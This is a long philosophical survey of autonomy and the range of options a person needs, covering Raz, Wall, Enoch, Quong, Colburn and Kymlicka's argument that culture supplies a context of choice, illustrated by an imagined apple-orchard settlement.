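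Wall also considers people who mistakenly believe they have a choice. Suppose Marta, at eighteen, had heard of a ship that took young people to a medical college, thought about it for months and decided to stay. Twenty years later she learns that the ship stopped sailing before she was born. Wall expects a person in this position to feel that their choice lacked something significant, even though they would have decided the same way if the options had been real. He concludes that autonomy depends partly on what a person could have done if they had decided differently.

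She has reason to regret that her decision settled nothing, since she would have ended up in the orchards even if she had packed her bags, though she might only be upset at having been wrong for so long. Still, she did spend months comparing two lives as carefully as anyone can from a distance. Believing in the imaginary ship made her approval better informed about her own priorities, but it gave her no control over her life.

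### Non-alienation and sovereignty

The two sides are describing different goods, which Enoch named in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017). *Non-alienation* means that a person's life fits their own deep commitments, and *sovereignty* means that the person makes the final decision. Enoch has since acknowledged that Brudney and Lantos drew much the same distinction earlier, in medical ethics.

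Enoch (2023), in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, uses an example to distinguish sovereignty, or having the last word, from acting in line with one's commitments. He is committed to a diet but gives in to temptation and eats a dessert. He has sovereignty because the decision is his, but it goes against his commitments. If his son instead takes the dessert away over his protests, what he eats fits his commitments, but he no longer has the last word.

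Theories of reflective identification are mainly about non-alienation. Enoch prefers to understand deep commitments roughly as Frankfurt does, as those that a person's higher-order attitudes endorse. Hurka and Wall are concerned with sovereignty, and Berlin's open doors are a condition of it. Marta has a high degree of non-alienation. She has sovereignty over her friendships and her supper, but very little over her occupation, faith or form of family. The 400 settlers who disapprove of their way of life have neither non-alienation nor sovereignty in these larger matters. A city lawyer who despises her profession but could leave it next week is alienated from her work, though she has sovereignty over it.

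Enoch uses "sovereignty" broadly enough that people can fail to be sovereign over which options they have. On a narrower use, sovereignty concerns only one's relation to other people. Marta might then have the last word on everything that anyone in the settlement can decide, since nobody overrules her as the son overrules his father. Wall gives a reason for the broader use. He thinks that acting on one's own will is more basic to autonomy than escaping the will of others, and he cites Frankfurt's remark that people can fail to act on a will of their own even if nobody else is controlling them. If the point of having the last word is to shape one's life, a desert that leaves only one way of life open can take it away as effectively as a relative who overrules one's decisions.

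Enoch adds that full autonomy requires more than having both goods at once. A skilled archer may hit the target, but the shot is not much of an achievement if a gust of wind happened to carry the arrow there. Similarly, a fully autonomous person's life fits their commitments *because* they had the last word. Enoch's main example is a man who keeps kosher and is easily tempted by bacon. His cafeteria puts the bacon below eye level, and he passes it by. He could have taken it, and passing it by fits his commitments, but the full explanation of why he did so includes where the owner put the bacon.

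We can also ask why Marta picks apples. She loves the work, but she would be doing it even if she hated it. Her love therefore does not explain why this is her life, and she did not bring about the match between her commitments and her life. Enoch stresses that autonomy comes in degrees, which is a reason to place Marta well above the Man in the Pit and well below someone who chose the orchards over a dozen other lives. Marina Oshana, who defends a social account of autonomy, is stricter. She denies that control over one's motives, even with the freedom to realise one's will, gives a person enough control over their life.

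It is up to Marta whether she approves of her life, as the 400 who withhold their approval show. Her own reflection explains her approval but not her occupation. The judgement is therefore her own, and a critic who calls it inauthentic is mistaken. But her approval has no effect on the main course of her life, which would be the same if she disapproved.

This matters most for the authority of her approval. Enoch observes that the power to consent is very close to sovereignty but not identical to it, because people can make an act permissible without deciding whether it happens. Marta keeps this power over what other settlers do to her. If the congregation wanted her to confess her sins in public, her refusal would make it wrong to force her, and her agreement would carry some moral weight. But nobody asked Marta's permission for the settlement to have no medical college, and her contentment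 is not permission.

### A life chosen and a life lived

Marta has had only one path open to her all her life, but many people start with several and then close most of them off. Wall finds two ideas of an autonomous life in Mill's remarks on Mormon polygamy, and such people can be autonomous under one but not the other. He takes the distinction from Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, who in *Harm to Self* (1986) separated "an autonomously chosen life" from "autonomous living", in which a person goes on making their own decisions. Wall asks us to suppose that the Mormon wives chose their marriages autonomously, whatever the real conditions were. Their lives would then be autonomously chosen, but they would not be living autonomously, because their husbands' authority leaves them too little to decide.

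Mill did not consistently favour either idea. He opposed forcible interference with the Mormons, but only if they let anyone dissatisfied leave. He also denied that the law should enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, on the grounds that freedom does not include the freedom to give it up. The right to leave makes sense of both positions, because a wife who can leave still has some control over her future, while a slave has none. Mill did not consider how easily a woman with children and no money could have left a settlement in the desert.

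Wall prefers the ongoing conception because people who sign away their future lose control over it, and he thinks an account of wellbeing should reflect that loss. This reason is not decisive, because someone who prefers the other conception can admit the loss and say that the person autonomously chose to accept it. We need to know both who chose the life and how much control it leaves the person living it, and we can miss one of these facts if we only call the whole life autonomous or not.

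Autonomous people don't have to keep every option open. Wall points out that binding commitments are one of the main ways people lead lives on their own terms. A marriage between equals closes off some futures but leaves both partners plenty to decide. On Wall's view, commitments go too far when they leave people without enough options to continue living autonomously. Humboldt was stricter, proposing that the law should never enforce personal engagements beyond a limited time and that either spouse should be able to end a marriage simply by declaring it. Mill thought this was too simple, because other people build their plans around a promise, and a marriage may produce children.

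A monk's vows of poverty, chastity and obedience limit his options to different degrees. Poverty and chastity rule out wealth and marriage, but he can still study, make music or teach. Obedience can limit him more, because an abbot may decide how he spends each hour. A monk who owed unlimited obedience would be close to Enoch's cult member, who follows a leader's detailed instructions without ever questioning them. The Catholic Church normally requires a novitiate of at least a year and then several years of temporary vows before permanent ones, which makes the monk's choice better informed. He also keeps some control after taking permanent vows, because he can still ask for release.

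At sixty, this monk and Marta might both be content, with equally fixed routines and no other way of life open to them. But the monk turned down other lives, and his vow gave his abbot a permission that Marta never gave anyone. That permission may weaken over forty years, particularly if he has changed in ways he could not have foreseen. Still, Wall holds that autonomy over a whole life takes precedence over autonomy during one part of it, so a person with few options at sixty can still have a substantially autonomous life. Judging how much authority the monk's approval has requires looking at the options he had at twenty as well as those he has now.

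The same is true of the settlement. Suppose its founders left a large city to build it, knowing they could never go back. They would be in the monk's position, and their approval would have authority because they had turned down other lives. Marta was born there, and her grandparents' choice was not hers. Any founders still alive to answer the survey might give exactly the same answers as she does, but they would be accepting an arrangement they had been free to refuse.

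## Must the options be good ones, and by whose standard?

Raz requires an adequate range of *valuable* options. The settlement case has so far mainly concerned the range, since picking apples is a decent life but the only one the settlers can lead. A society could instead offer hundreds of life-paths, hardly any of them worth pursuing. Whether its members' approval would count for more than the settlers' depends on what bad options contribute to autonomy and on who is entitled to judge which options are bad.

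### Two claims about bad options

Raz wrote that autonomy is "valuable only if exercised in pursuit of the good". In the next sentence he added that the ideal of autonomy requires only that morally acceptable options be available. *Autonomy and Options* calls the first claim the Autonomy/Value Link. Readers often treat the second as part of it. For example, Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, summarises Raz as holding that autonomy is valuable only when people exercise it for the good, and "thus" that people who have no opportunity to do evil have lost nothing of moral importance.

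The value link alone does not show that bad options add nothing. Suppose Marta, the contented apple picker, could have joined a gang of robbers. If the value link holds, a career in robbery would have done her no good, however freely she chose it. But the link does not settle whether picking apples is worth more to her when she has turned robbery down than when she never had the chance. To rule that out, we need a further premise, that an option contributes to a person's autonomy only if the person takes it up. Hurka points out that people who choose block some options as well as realising one, which is a reason to reject that premise.

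Burra's summary is also stronger than Raz's sentence about acceptable options, because it implies that bad options add nothing important, whereas Raz says only that autonomy doesn't require them. The stronger claim doesn't follow from the weaker one, just as a cyclist who doesn't need a second bicycle might still gain something from having one.

The value link itself has much in its favour. Burra points out that it helps Raz explain why some freedoms matter more than others. A law against cruelty to animals, for example, takes away a freedom that hardly anyone thinks is precious. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* adds that if autonomy is equally compatible with good and bad actions, it is hard to see why people treat it as an ideal.

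Enoch nevertheless concludes in *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* that both of Raz's claims are too strong, and that Raz would have to revise some of his political arguments. A comparison gives this conclusion some support. Two brothers each waste ten years on get-rich schemes. One thinks up his own schemes, while the other works on his uncle's because there is no other work in the valley. Many people would say that the first brother's decade was at least his own mistake, and that this is worth something. Raz could answer that a wasted decade is no better for being self-inflicted. The comparison makes the word "only" in the value link look doubtful, though it doesn't refute Raz.

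The value link is least plausible where approval is supposed to confer authority. A patient who refuses an operation for a silly reason has still refused it, and the surgeon must not operate. Wall sets such cases aside because he is asking only what autonomy contributes to a person's wellbeing. Even if the value link is true, it limits how much good autonomy does people, and their consent could still count when they choose badly.

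### The pebble-splitter and Gauguin

Wall describes a man who spends his time splitting pebbles on a beach. The activity is pointless, and he may not even enjoy it, but he finds that he wants to do it. On Raz's view, the man must believe that splitting pebbles is good in some way. Since it isn't, what he really wants is a worthwhile activity that he has mistaken this one for, and letting him split pebbles doesn't serve his interests.

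Wall thinks this is mostly right, but he adds two qualifications. The man might want to split pebbles without believing he has any reason to, and if there is value in getting what one wants, he could benefit. Wall also thinks the option might benefit someone who refuses it. Suppose a woman has several good options and a worthless one, and decides after some thought not to spend her life on the worthless one. Wall finds it plausible that this decision enhances her autonomy, since her life is worthwhile partly because she made sure it would be.

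If he is right, bad options can add something, though probably not much, and people rarely lack them. Holtzapffel (2020), in *The Place of Autonomy in Joseph Raz's Liberal perfectionism*, reports Raz's answer to the related worry that people need bad options to develop moral virtue. Raz thought that no society could remove every bad option, and that even good options leave room for acting badly. Marta could have neglected her trees, cheated her neighbours or spent every harvest drunk. Because she did none of these things, her life is more her own than it would be if the settlement had made idleness and dishonesty impossible, but more bad options would not give her a choice between good lives.

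The case of Gauguin is a more serious problem for Raz. Wall borrows it from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who based it loosely on the painter's life. Gauguin can go to Polynesia and paint his masterpieces only if he abandons his family. Leaving them is wrong, so on Raz's view he would lose nothing important if he were unable to leave. Wall disagrees, because Gauguin has put so much into his art that painting is probably a *vital option* for him, which is Wall's term for an option a person needs to go on living the life they have chosen.

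Wall can say this without rejecting the value link, because great painting is a good that Gauguin pursues, although in a bad way. Williams thought that artistic success might justify the decision to leave and would depend partly on luck, but that even a successful Gauguin could not justify himself to the people he had let down. Wall needs only the weaker claim that the decision could make Gauguin's own life better in some respect, even if it was wrong overall. He also distinguishes having an interest in an option from having a claim to it. Gauguin may have an interest in being able to leave, but nobody has a claim to opportunities to wrong other people.

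A defender of Raz could reply that Gauguin needs only the chance to paint, which is not immoral. He has to desert his family only because of his circumstances, and a patron who paid for them all to sail together might remove the conflict. Wall himself grants that Gauguin's life would have gone better if his art had not required him to do wrong. The example therefore gives a society no reason to supply bad options. But when a person's circumstances let him achieve a great good only by doing wrong, preventing the wrong also deprives him of the good.

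### Options that look good and options that are good

Wall holds that the quality of an option set has two dimensions, in addition to the number and variety of the options. One is how well the options serve the person's own outlook, now and as it is likely to develop in the near future. The other is how good the options are in fact.

A set of options can fail on either dimension. Tomas, the settler who longs to be a doctor, would gain good options if the settlement acquired a fishing fleet, a weaving school and a professional choir, but none of them would interest him. On Wall's view, a set that contains nothing to engage a person does not serve that person's autonomy, however good its options are.

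Now suppose that a teacher instead opens twenty schools of medicine, each devoted to a different method of bloodletting. Tomas believes that all the methods cure the sick, so he thinks he has never had so much choice, but each of these careers would consist mainly of harming patients. Wall thinks people in this position can realise autonomy, as long as they see their options as worthwhile and have a will of their own. On this view, the actual quality of the options affects how much good Tomas's autonomy does him, not whether he has it. An option can also become worse while people go on admiring it, as some fear will happen to skilled work when machines do it better.

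Adding an option can make a set of options worse. In Wall's extreme example, from the story of Ulysses, nobody who hears the sirens' song can resist it. Milder temptations can also draw people away from plans they care about. But some temptations introduce people to lives they are glad to have found, so this is not a reason to remove them all.

A person's approval of his life carries less weight if none of his options appeal to him, or if he misjudges the one he chooses. If Tomas settles for weaving because nothing else appeals to him either, he has had little say in his life, and any approval he gives it has less authority. If he approves of a career in bloodletting because he thinks it saves lives, his approval is poor evidence that the career is good, no matter how many other careers he turned down.

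### May a government judge which options are good?

Raz thinks governments have a duty to provide valuable options, so somebody in government has to decide which options are valuable. He lets governments act on such judgements through taxes and subsidies. The legal and political philosopher Jeremy Waldron criticised Raz's perfectionism in 1989. The political philosopher Jonathan Quong attacked it at length in *Liberalism Without Perfection* (2011) and summarised his objections in an interview with Marshall, *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*. Quong argues that Raz must accept either much less perfectionism than he wants or much more interference.

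*In Defence of Comprehensive Liberalism* (Colburn 2012) sets out Quong's reconstruction of Raz's case against coercion. The state should not reduce people's ability to choose the good autonomously merely to stop them choosing badly. In practice, coercion always reduces that ability, since people in prison can't pursue many good options either. So the state should not coerce people to keep them away from bad options.

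Quong objects that this makes people's rights depend on the state of technology. Suppose a government could hypnotise its citizens so that they never thought of watching a Michael Bay film, his example of a bad option. They could still choose among good options as before. Raz's argument doesn't seem to rule this out, yet it would be profoundly illiberal.

Quong's example relies on Raz's view that people lose nothing important when they lose a bad option. If refusing a bad option can express a person's autonomy, the hypnotist does take something away, though perhaps too little to explain why the hypnosis is so objectionable. Colburn suggests a better explanation. He argues that autonomous people are responsible for how well their lives match their values, because they bring this about through their own free actions and others can properly praise or blame them for it. Successful coercion always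 reduces this responsibility, so it damages autonomy even when it removes only bad options. His argument is about coercion, but it seems to cover hypnosis too, since hypnotised citizens deserve no credit for avoiding bad films.

Raz could also object that hypnosis is a form of manipulation, which violates people's independence. Quong replies that subsidies are manipulative too. Billingham (2017), in *Liberal Perfectionism and Quong's Internal Conception of Political Liberalism*, explains that Quong's reply relies on Robert Nozick's account of manipulation. Roughly, people manipulate someone when they deliberately change that person's situation to produce a choice the person would not otherwise have made, and the person preferred the original situation. Suppose the settlement's council taxes every settler ten coins to make theatre tickets cheaper. A man who would have spent his coins on beer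 now goes to the theatre, but he would rather have kept the money and decided for himself.

Billingham answers on Raz's behalf that this begs the question. By Quong's own account, an intervention is manipulative only if the situation before it was morally acceptable. If the settlers owe one another an adequate range of options and have not provided it, the situation before the tax was not acceptable, and the ten coins were not entirely the beer drinker's to keep. This is a good reply, but it defends only the subsidies that people need for an adequate range. It would not defend an opera subsidy in a rich city that already has a thousand life-paths, where the government wants citizens to watch less football and more opera.

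Quong then asks why people who have their fair share of rights and resources would need the subsidies to pursue good options. Perfectionists might answer that people often don't know what is good for them, or lack the willpower to pursue it. Quong thinks a government that acts on such a judgement treats competent adults as if they couldn't run their own lives, which is wrong unless there are compelling reasons for it. He makes an exception for public goods, which markets undersupply even when everyone chooses sensibly. But he thinks few perfectionist policies provide public goods, because theatres and galleries, for example, can turn away people who don't pay.

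Raz's account of social forms suggests a reply. A theatre can choose whom to sell tickets to, but no individual can buy a theatrical tradition. Similarly, Tomas could be wise, strong-willed and fairly paid and still be unable to become a doctor in a settlement with no medical college. A council could found one because its people want a pursuit that none of them can create alone, and this would not imply that Tomas makes bad decisions. But a council with no opinion about which lives are best could act for the same reason, so the reply defends the subsidy without defending perfectionism.

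Quong also denies that knowing what is good for people gives anyone authority over them. Suppose a man would do better to learn chess than to watch repeats of his favourite sitcom, and his aunt sees this more clearly than he does. That gives her no authority over how he spends his evenings. A perfectionist can reply that a subsidy isn't an order, and that the state is more like an aunt who buys her nephew a chess set and leaves him to decide whether to use it. But the state, unlike the aunt, pays for the gift by taxing him.

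### Promoting autonomy without ranking lives

Colburn wants to keep the duty to promote autonomy but drop judgements about which lives are good. In *Anti-Perfectionisms and Autonomy* (2010), he defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what a valuable life is and living by that decision. He thinks this is also the core of Raz's view of autonomy, and that the insistence on good options belongs to Raz's theory of wellbeing.

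Colburn's argument uses three imaginary people who say what is valuable in life. Anne says it is playing Bach's Cello Suites flawlessly, Barbara says it is satisfying one's desires, and Carol says it is following one's parents' values. Acting on Barbara's advice requires knowing what one desires, whereas acting on Carol's requires knowing what one's parents judge to be valuable. Colburn calls a value *second-order* if, like Carol's, its definition refers to further judgements of value and leaves their content open. Anne's and Barbara's values are *first-order*. Autonomy, as he defines it, is second-order, because nobody can work out what an autonomous life would be for Marta without knowing what she judges to be valuable.

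Colburn argues that opponents of perfectionism nearly always have first-order values in mind, such as those of medieval Catholicism or utilitarianism. A state can therefore promote autonomy and still be neutral in the sense they care about. It would help Marta live by her own judgement, whether she favours music or apples, without having to decide which is better.

A second-order value can still be repressive. Colburn mentions the ideal of living as a slave for all but one day of the year and doing what one thinks valuable on that day. He replies that a state committed to autonomy would have ample reason to reject such ideals. In *Avoiding the Whiff of Paradox in the Liberal Promotion of Autonomy*, Rudisill (2012) objects that Colburn's position is not distinct from existing ones, and that it either forbids too much or permits too much. Colburn (2012) denies both charges in *Autonomy-minded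 Anti-perfectionism*.

Colburn's state would be less clearly neutral towards the settlers. If their congregation teaches that a good life consists in obeying God, a state that promotes deciding for oneself has taken a side against that teaching. Quong similarly objects that autonomy is as controversial as rival ideals. Colburn answers that a concern for autonomy is the only credible reason for being neutral between ways of life. Quong would not accept this, because he bases neutrality on fair cooperation between free and equal citizens, who may or may not value autonomy.

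### What can a non-perfectionist still require?

People who reject perfectionism can still say that some options don't count. They can exclude robbery because it wrongs the victims, which is a judgement about justice and not about whether robbers lead good lives. They can also insist on accurate information. Telling Tomas that bloodletting kills patients corrects a false belief without ranking medicine above fishing.

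A further possible test is whether informed people with different outlooks would find an option worth taking up. Informed people know what a life is like and what it leads to, but they need not accept a particular creed. The test should not require people of every outlook to agree about each option, because a single atheist could then rule out the monastery, and few options would be left. It should still require more than one person's approval, since someone might approve even of splitting pebbles.

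Applying the test to the whole option set is more workable. For each of many outlooks, the set should contain several life-paths that informed people with that outlook would find worth taking up. The monastery then counts towards what devout people need and the medical college towards what Tomas needs, and no official has to compare them. A great many people would find work in the orchards worth taking up, so the settlement's one life-path is valuable by this standard, but nobody there has several such options. The outlooks must also include some that are rare or absent in the society. Otherwise a society could pass the test by raising everyone to admire the few lives it offers.

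Political liberals like Quong have their own reason to take this standard seriously. Quong puts great weight on people's capacity to plan, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life, and that capacity is of little use to someone who has only one plan available. He might still say that citizens owe one another only fair shares of rights and resources. But a fair share of the settlement's apple harvest would not get Tomas any closer to being a doctor.

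A perfectionist could use the same test, treating informed people's opinions as evidence of which lives are good. Perfectionists and non-perfectionists would then disagree about only a few options. Suppose a craft is dying out because no informed person wants to practise it. A perfectionist who is convinced of its worth has a reason to save it, but a non-perfectionist has a reason only if people with some other outlook, perhaps the settlers' grandchildren, might want to take it up.

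## What does a culture contribute to a person's options?

Tomas can't become a doctor because the settlement has no medical college, but he knows what a doctor is and why someone might want to be one. The Canadian political philosopher Will Kymlicka argued that people get both their options and this understanding of them from their culture. He set out the argument in *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989) and revised it in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). He concluded that liberals have a reason to protect minority cultures, because members of those cultures need them in order to be free.

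### From freedom to culture

Kymlicka was answering the philosopher Charles Taylor, who held that people can become autonomous only in a certain kind of society and culture. Taylor called this the *social thesis*. He thought that liberals denied it, and that their neutrality between ways of life would prevent them from protecting a culture of freedom anyway. Kymlicka (2016), in *Liberalism, Community and Culture Twenty-Five Years On*, recalls that he had no quarrel with the social thesis and wanted to show that liberals could accept it without becoming perfectionists. His argument has five steps:

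1. A good life is one that a person leads "from the inside", by their own beliefs about what is valuable.
2. Those beliefs may be mistaken, so people must be free to question and revise them.
3. People can choose or revise a way of life only if they have options.
4. Their culture provides these options, and its language and history make the options meaningful.
5. So people need secure access to a culture in order to be free.

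The first step implies that forcing people to act on a value they reject does not improve their lives. If the settlement's congregation dragged an unbeliever to its services every week, he would not benefit. The second step adds a reason for Wall's view that one free choice early in life is not enough, since people may later discover that they were wrong.

De Schutter's *The Liberal Linguistic Turn* quotes Kymlicka's remark that in deciding how to live "we do not start de novo". People begin with the beliefs and examples around them, then keep some and reject others. Their culture also helps them see the point of an activity. A woman who has never heard of prayer might spend a night in a monastery and see men get out of bed to sing in an empty building. She could copy everything they do and still have no idea why anyone would give up a family for it. Before she can judge whether the monks'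 life is worth leading, she has to learn what it means to them. Kymlicka borrows the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's description of culture as the spectacles through which people identify experiences as valuable.

Kymlicka uses the term *context of choice* for the cultural setting that supplies options and makes them meaningful. He argues that belonging to a culture is a *primary good* in John Rawls's sense, something people need whatever they want from life. Rawls had assumed that everyone in a state shares one culture, in which case nobody would lack this good. But members of a minority may well lack it if the majority's decisions erode their culture.

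Marta judges orchard work by standards she learned in the settlement. If Kymlicka is right, this alone doesn't undermine her approval of her life, because everyone learns their standards somewhere. A critic would have to show that the settlement failed to give her the means to question those standards, or that it gave her nothing else to choose.

### What has to survive when a culture changes

Kymlicka distinguishes the existence of a culture from its character at a given time. The character includes people's current norms and values, and institutions such as their churches and political parties. Members should be free to change all of these. Only the cultural community itself, which Kymlicka also calls the cultural structure, needs protection. So even if freedom depends on a culture, a government does not protect freedom by banning new religions or unfamiliar kinds of family.

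Kymlicka's example is Quebec's Quiet Revolution, which rapidly and permanently changed the province's schools, politics and religious life in the 1960s. The culture's character changed, but he held that it remained the same culture. In his view, a minority may protect itself against decisions made by outsiders, who might otherwise move in, outvote the members and rewrite the rules on owning land. It may not use the same powers to silence members who want to change its customs.

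Callan, in *Kymlicka on Cultural Rights and Liberalism*, thinks the distinction between a culture's survival and its character is too crude. Quebecers kept a context of choice while much else changed because their institutions were strong and flexible enough to maintain social peace. The community within China's borders also survived the Cultural Revolution, but its institutions broke down on a massive scale. A Quebec student who lost her faith could still finish her degree, whereas a Chinese student whose university had closed could not. So a culture's survival has to include some of what Kymlicka assigned to its character. The objection succeeds because a population can survive while offering its members few options.

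In the 1995 book, Kymlicka described more fully what has to survive. A *societal culture* consists of shared institutions, memories and values, and offers its members "meaningful ways of life across the full range of human activities", including education, religion, recreation and work. Such cultures usually have their own territory and language, and Kymlicka thinks they are nearly always national cultures. He drew on the social theorist Ernest Gellner, who linked modernisation to the spread of a standard language through schools, government and a common economy. Callan finds this account much clearer, because institutions can last for generations while people use them in new ways.

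The settlement arguably meets Kymlicka's definition of a societal culture, since its people have work, worship, schooling and family life, but it offers them only one life-path. In *Uncertain Theoretical Foundations of Cultural Rights*, Spinner-Halev (2016) takes societal cultures to be large enough to offer a university education and a wide choice of jobs, which he thinks would require at least a million people. Kymlicka may well have had this in mind, but his definition requires a culture to cover every area of life without setting a minimum number of options in each. So even if people can't be free without a societal culture, having one does not guarantee them an adequate range of options.

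### Margalit and Raz on encompassing groups

Raz developed a similar argument with the philosopher Avishai Margalit in *National Self-Determination* (Margalit and Raz 1990), which discusses what they call *encompassing groups*. These groups have a culture that affects many important areas of life, from careers and leisure to what spouses expect of each other. They are too large for all their members to know each other, and belonging to them is an important part of how people see themselves. Nobody has to achieve anything to belong. As Margalit and Raz put it, being a good Irishman is an achievement, but being an Irishman is not. Readers of fiction are not an encompassing group, because they share a hobby rather than a culture that shapes the rest of their lives.

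According to Margalit and Raz, familiarity with a culture "determines the boundaries of the imaginable", while taking part in it determines what is feasible. The settlement's would-be sea captain, for example, can imagine a life that is not feasible for him.

Kymlicka agrees with Margalit and Raz that groups matter morally because of what they do for individuals, and that members lose opportunities when their culture decays. In *Liberal Theories of Multiculturalism*, he counts Raz as an ally who also ties people's autonomy to access to their own culture. But Margalit and Raz claim less for any particular culture. They say that a person can belong to several encompassing groups at once, and that some religions, social classes and racial groups qualify as well as nations. Strangers can take part in another culture's activities, with a handicap that is not always serious. People can even change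 cultures, although this is slow and painful and rarely succeeds completely.

They are also more cautious than Kymlicka about self-government. They think an encompassing group has a case for governing itself only where doing so would help its members, which depends on the circumstances. Independence might protect a group from persecution, but it might also ruin its economy. In his 1995 book, Kymlicka gives national minorities a much more general right to enough authority to control their own future.

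Kymlicka and Raz also disagree about cultures that restrict their members' freedom. As Kymlicka reads him, Raz thinks that a group deserves support only if it respects and enables its members' autonomy, and that members must have an effective right to leave. Kymlicka replies that Raz never explains why a state may impose liberal norms on indigenous peoples it has colonised. This is a fair criticism of Raz's view of state authority, but it doesn't affect the claim that a culture provides options, since a people can have a right to govern itself even if its culture offers its members few options.

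### Does a person need one culture?

In *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1991), Jeremy Waldron accepts that options get their meaning from culture but denies that they must all get it from the same culture. He describes an Irish-American who eats Chinese food, reads her children Grimm's fairy tales and listens to Italian opera. She understands these fragments of different cultures well enough to enjoy them. Waldron concludes that people need access to a variety of stories and roles, not membership in a culture.

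Kymlicka replied that this woman is enjoying the variety within one societal culture rather than moving between several. Her culture is that of English-speaking Americans, which has absorbed Chinese restaurants and German fairy tales. Waldron thinks this kind of answer makes the idea of a separate culture trivial, because if everything that reaches a person counts as part of her culture, each person might as well have a culture of her own.

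Waldron's examples are mostly small pleasures, which people can easily enjoy outside the culture they came from. A life-path is harder to assemble from fragments. The same woman could not be a judge without courts, law schools and a public that accepts verdicts, all working in a language she speaks well. Her need for institutions that fit together supports Kymlicka. But the institutions behind her career need not belong to the same culture as those behind her faith or her marriage. A surgeon might train in English, worship in Arabic and marry according to the customs of her grandparents' village. Perry (2014) draws this conclusion in *Autonomy, Culture and Nationality in Will Kymlicka's Liberal Multiculturalism*, arguing that people belong to several cultural groups, which provide contexts for different choices, and that autonomy doesn't require one context that covers everything.

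De Schutter also allows for more than one culture, but he thinks this leaves Kymlicka's main point intact. Many people in Catalonia and Brussels are at home in two languages, each with its own metaphors, stories and expectations. A bilingual Catalan who reads a Scandinavian novel reads it in Spanish or Catalan translation and makes sense of it in those terms. On this view, people can interpret what comes from other cultures because they already have at least one well-developed framework. This seems right about childhood, since a child has to learn at least one language thoroughly before borrowing from others.

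National borders don't reliably mark where such a framework ends. Callan moved from Canada to a post at Stanford University and found the same shops, a similar suburb and colleagues who had the same academic conversations. He contrasts himself with a Latina student who comes to Stanford from a rural community a hundred miles away. Her family may have lived in California for generations, yet she could find the move far more disruptive than he did. If societal cultures are national, Kymlicka's theory implies that Callan changed cultures and the student did not.

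### Would any culture do?

Suppose a large city absorbed the settlement, closed its school and taught all the children in the city's language. The settlers would lose their culture but gain access to another, with far more life-paths. The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Moshe Halbertal argued in 1994 that Kymlicka could not object to such a change on grounds of freedom, because if people need culture as a context of choice, the majority's culture can provide one too. Spinner-Halev gives the example of Pierre Trudeau, who as Canada's prime minister called for an end to the separate recognition of indigenous peoples. Trudeau wanted to integrate them into Canadian culture, not leave them without one.

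De Schutter finds the same reasoning among the French revolutionaries. In 1794 the Abbé Grégoire presented a report to the national assembly on how to abolish France's local dialects. Like later defenders of minorities, Grégoire believed that people's language shapes the ideas and choices they have, but he inferred that the state should free villagers from their narrow surroundings by teaching them all French. The premise that culture structures choice therefore supports assimilation at least as easily as protection. If only the number of options mattered, assimilation would often be the better policy.

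Kymlicka has offered several reasons why people need their own culture. In his first book, he appealed to self-respect, arguing that people's upbringing remains part of who they are, so contempt for their culture harms them. He also appealed to fairness. A state can do without an official religion, but it has to run its schools and offices in some language, so the majority automatically gets support for its culture. In a note published in 2001, he granted that either the minority's culture or the dominant one could in principle satisfy a person's interest in autonomy, but he thought that people's identity gives them a powerful reason to choose their own.

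These are serious reasons, but none of them is about having options. Spinner-Halev argues that the foundations of Kymlicka's theory became less certain as he revised it. In 1989 Kymlicka used self-respect to help explain why people need their own culture, but the same argument would apply to a church or even a sports team, since people may stake their self-respect on those too. His 1995 book gives self-respect a smaller role and reserves the strongest protection for societal cultures, which are large enough to provide a real context of choice. Spinner-Halev thinks this change was sensible, because no state could give strong rights to every group. But it leaves the theory relying mainly on the context of choice, which doesn't explain why anyone needs a specific culture. He adds that many societal cultures grew large by absorbing smaller ones, so the theory protects the results of a process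 that was often wrong by the theory's own standards.

Kymlicka's treatment of immigrants raises a related difficulty. He holds that people who emigrate voluntarily waive their right to live in their original societal culture. Spinner-Halev objects that many had little choice, and repeats the political theorist Joseph Carens's point that liberals don't usually let people give up basic rights. If living in one's own culture were a condition of freedom, moving abroad should not cancel the claim to it. Kymlicka later argued, more convincingly, that newcomers who set up self-governing societies on a state's territory would be repeating what colonial settlers did. That explains why immigrants can't demand a societal culture of their own, but it also means that the culture of their new country must be able to meet their need for a context of choice.

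The best argument that people need their own culture starts from the lives they already have. De Schutter points out that adults have made their choices from the options their culture gave them, and that those choices need the same culture to keep making sense. A fifty-year-old storyteller, for example, may have worked all her life in a small language. The majority's culture may offer her many occupations, but not an audience that catches her allusions. She could translate some of her stories and start again, though De Schutter thinks such repairs never fully restore the freedom people lose. Raz and Wall have a similar reason for giving extra protection to options on which people have built their lives.

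This argument protects the storyteller more than it protects Callan, who could carry on with almost everything he cared about in a new country. It also protects living people but not their descendants. Adoption shows that a newborn could grow up in any language, although De Schutter thinks children usually do best in their parents' culture because it is the one their parents can guide them through. Over several generations, a community can change its language without anyone losing an adequate range of options. Brussels was predominantly Dutch-speaking at the end of the nineteenth century and predominantly French-speaking a hundred years later. If grandparents spoke Dutch, parents spoke both and children leaned towards French, each generation may have had a full context of choice.

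### What Kymlicka conceded and what remains

Callan calls Kymlicka's 1989 argument "underspecified", partly because Kymlicka doesn't say what people would still lack if they had their liberties and a good education but no secure culture. His main example, the indigenous peoples of Canada, can't settle this. Settlers and governments took their land, broke treaties and forced their children into schools designed to assimilate them. We can condemn this treatment without a theory of culture, so condemning it doesn't show that losing a context of choice is a separate wrong.

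Culture contributes to a person's options partly because liberty and education depend on it. A legal right to practise medicine and a good grounding in biology would be of little use to Tomas without the social forms of medicine. But this also gives Callan some support, because culture may matter mainly as a component of the familiar goods rather than as another item on the list.

In his 2016 reply Kymlicka accepted most of his critics' objections. He agreed that he had never explained precisely how a culture's structure differs from its character, and that the claim to one's own culture needs qualification, for instance where a culture is very small or where cultures merge slowly. He granted that there is usually more than one policy towards minorities that would respect people's interest in autonomy. He now thinks many minority rights have a more direct basis, such as the injustice of colonisation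 or the agreements on which a federation was founded.

He maintained that liberals can recognise how much individual choice depends on culture, and that a neutral state can protect the cultural conditions of freedom. He noted that his critics had disputed neither claim. He also thinks his critics' objections and the additional grounds for minority rights partly offset each other. That is a reasonable defence of his politics, because an indigenous people's right to govern itself need not depend on a theory of options. But it confirms that the argument about options is weaker than it first appeared.

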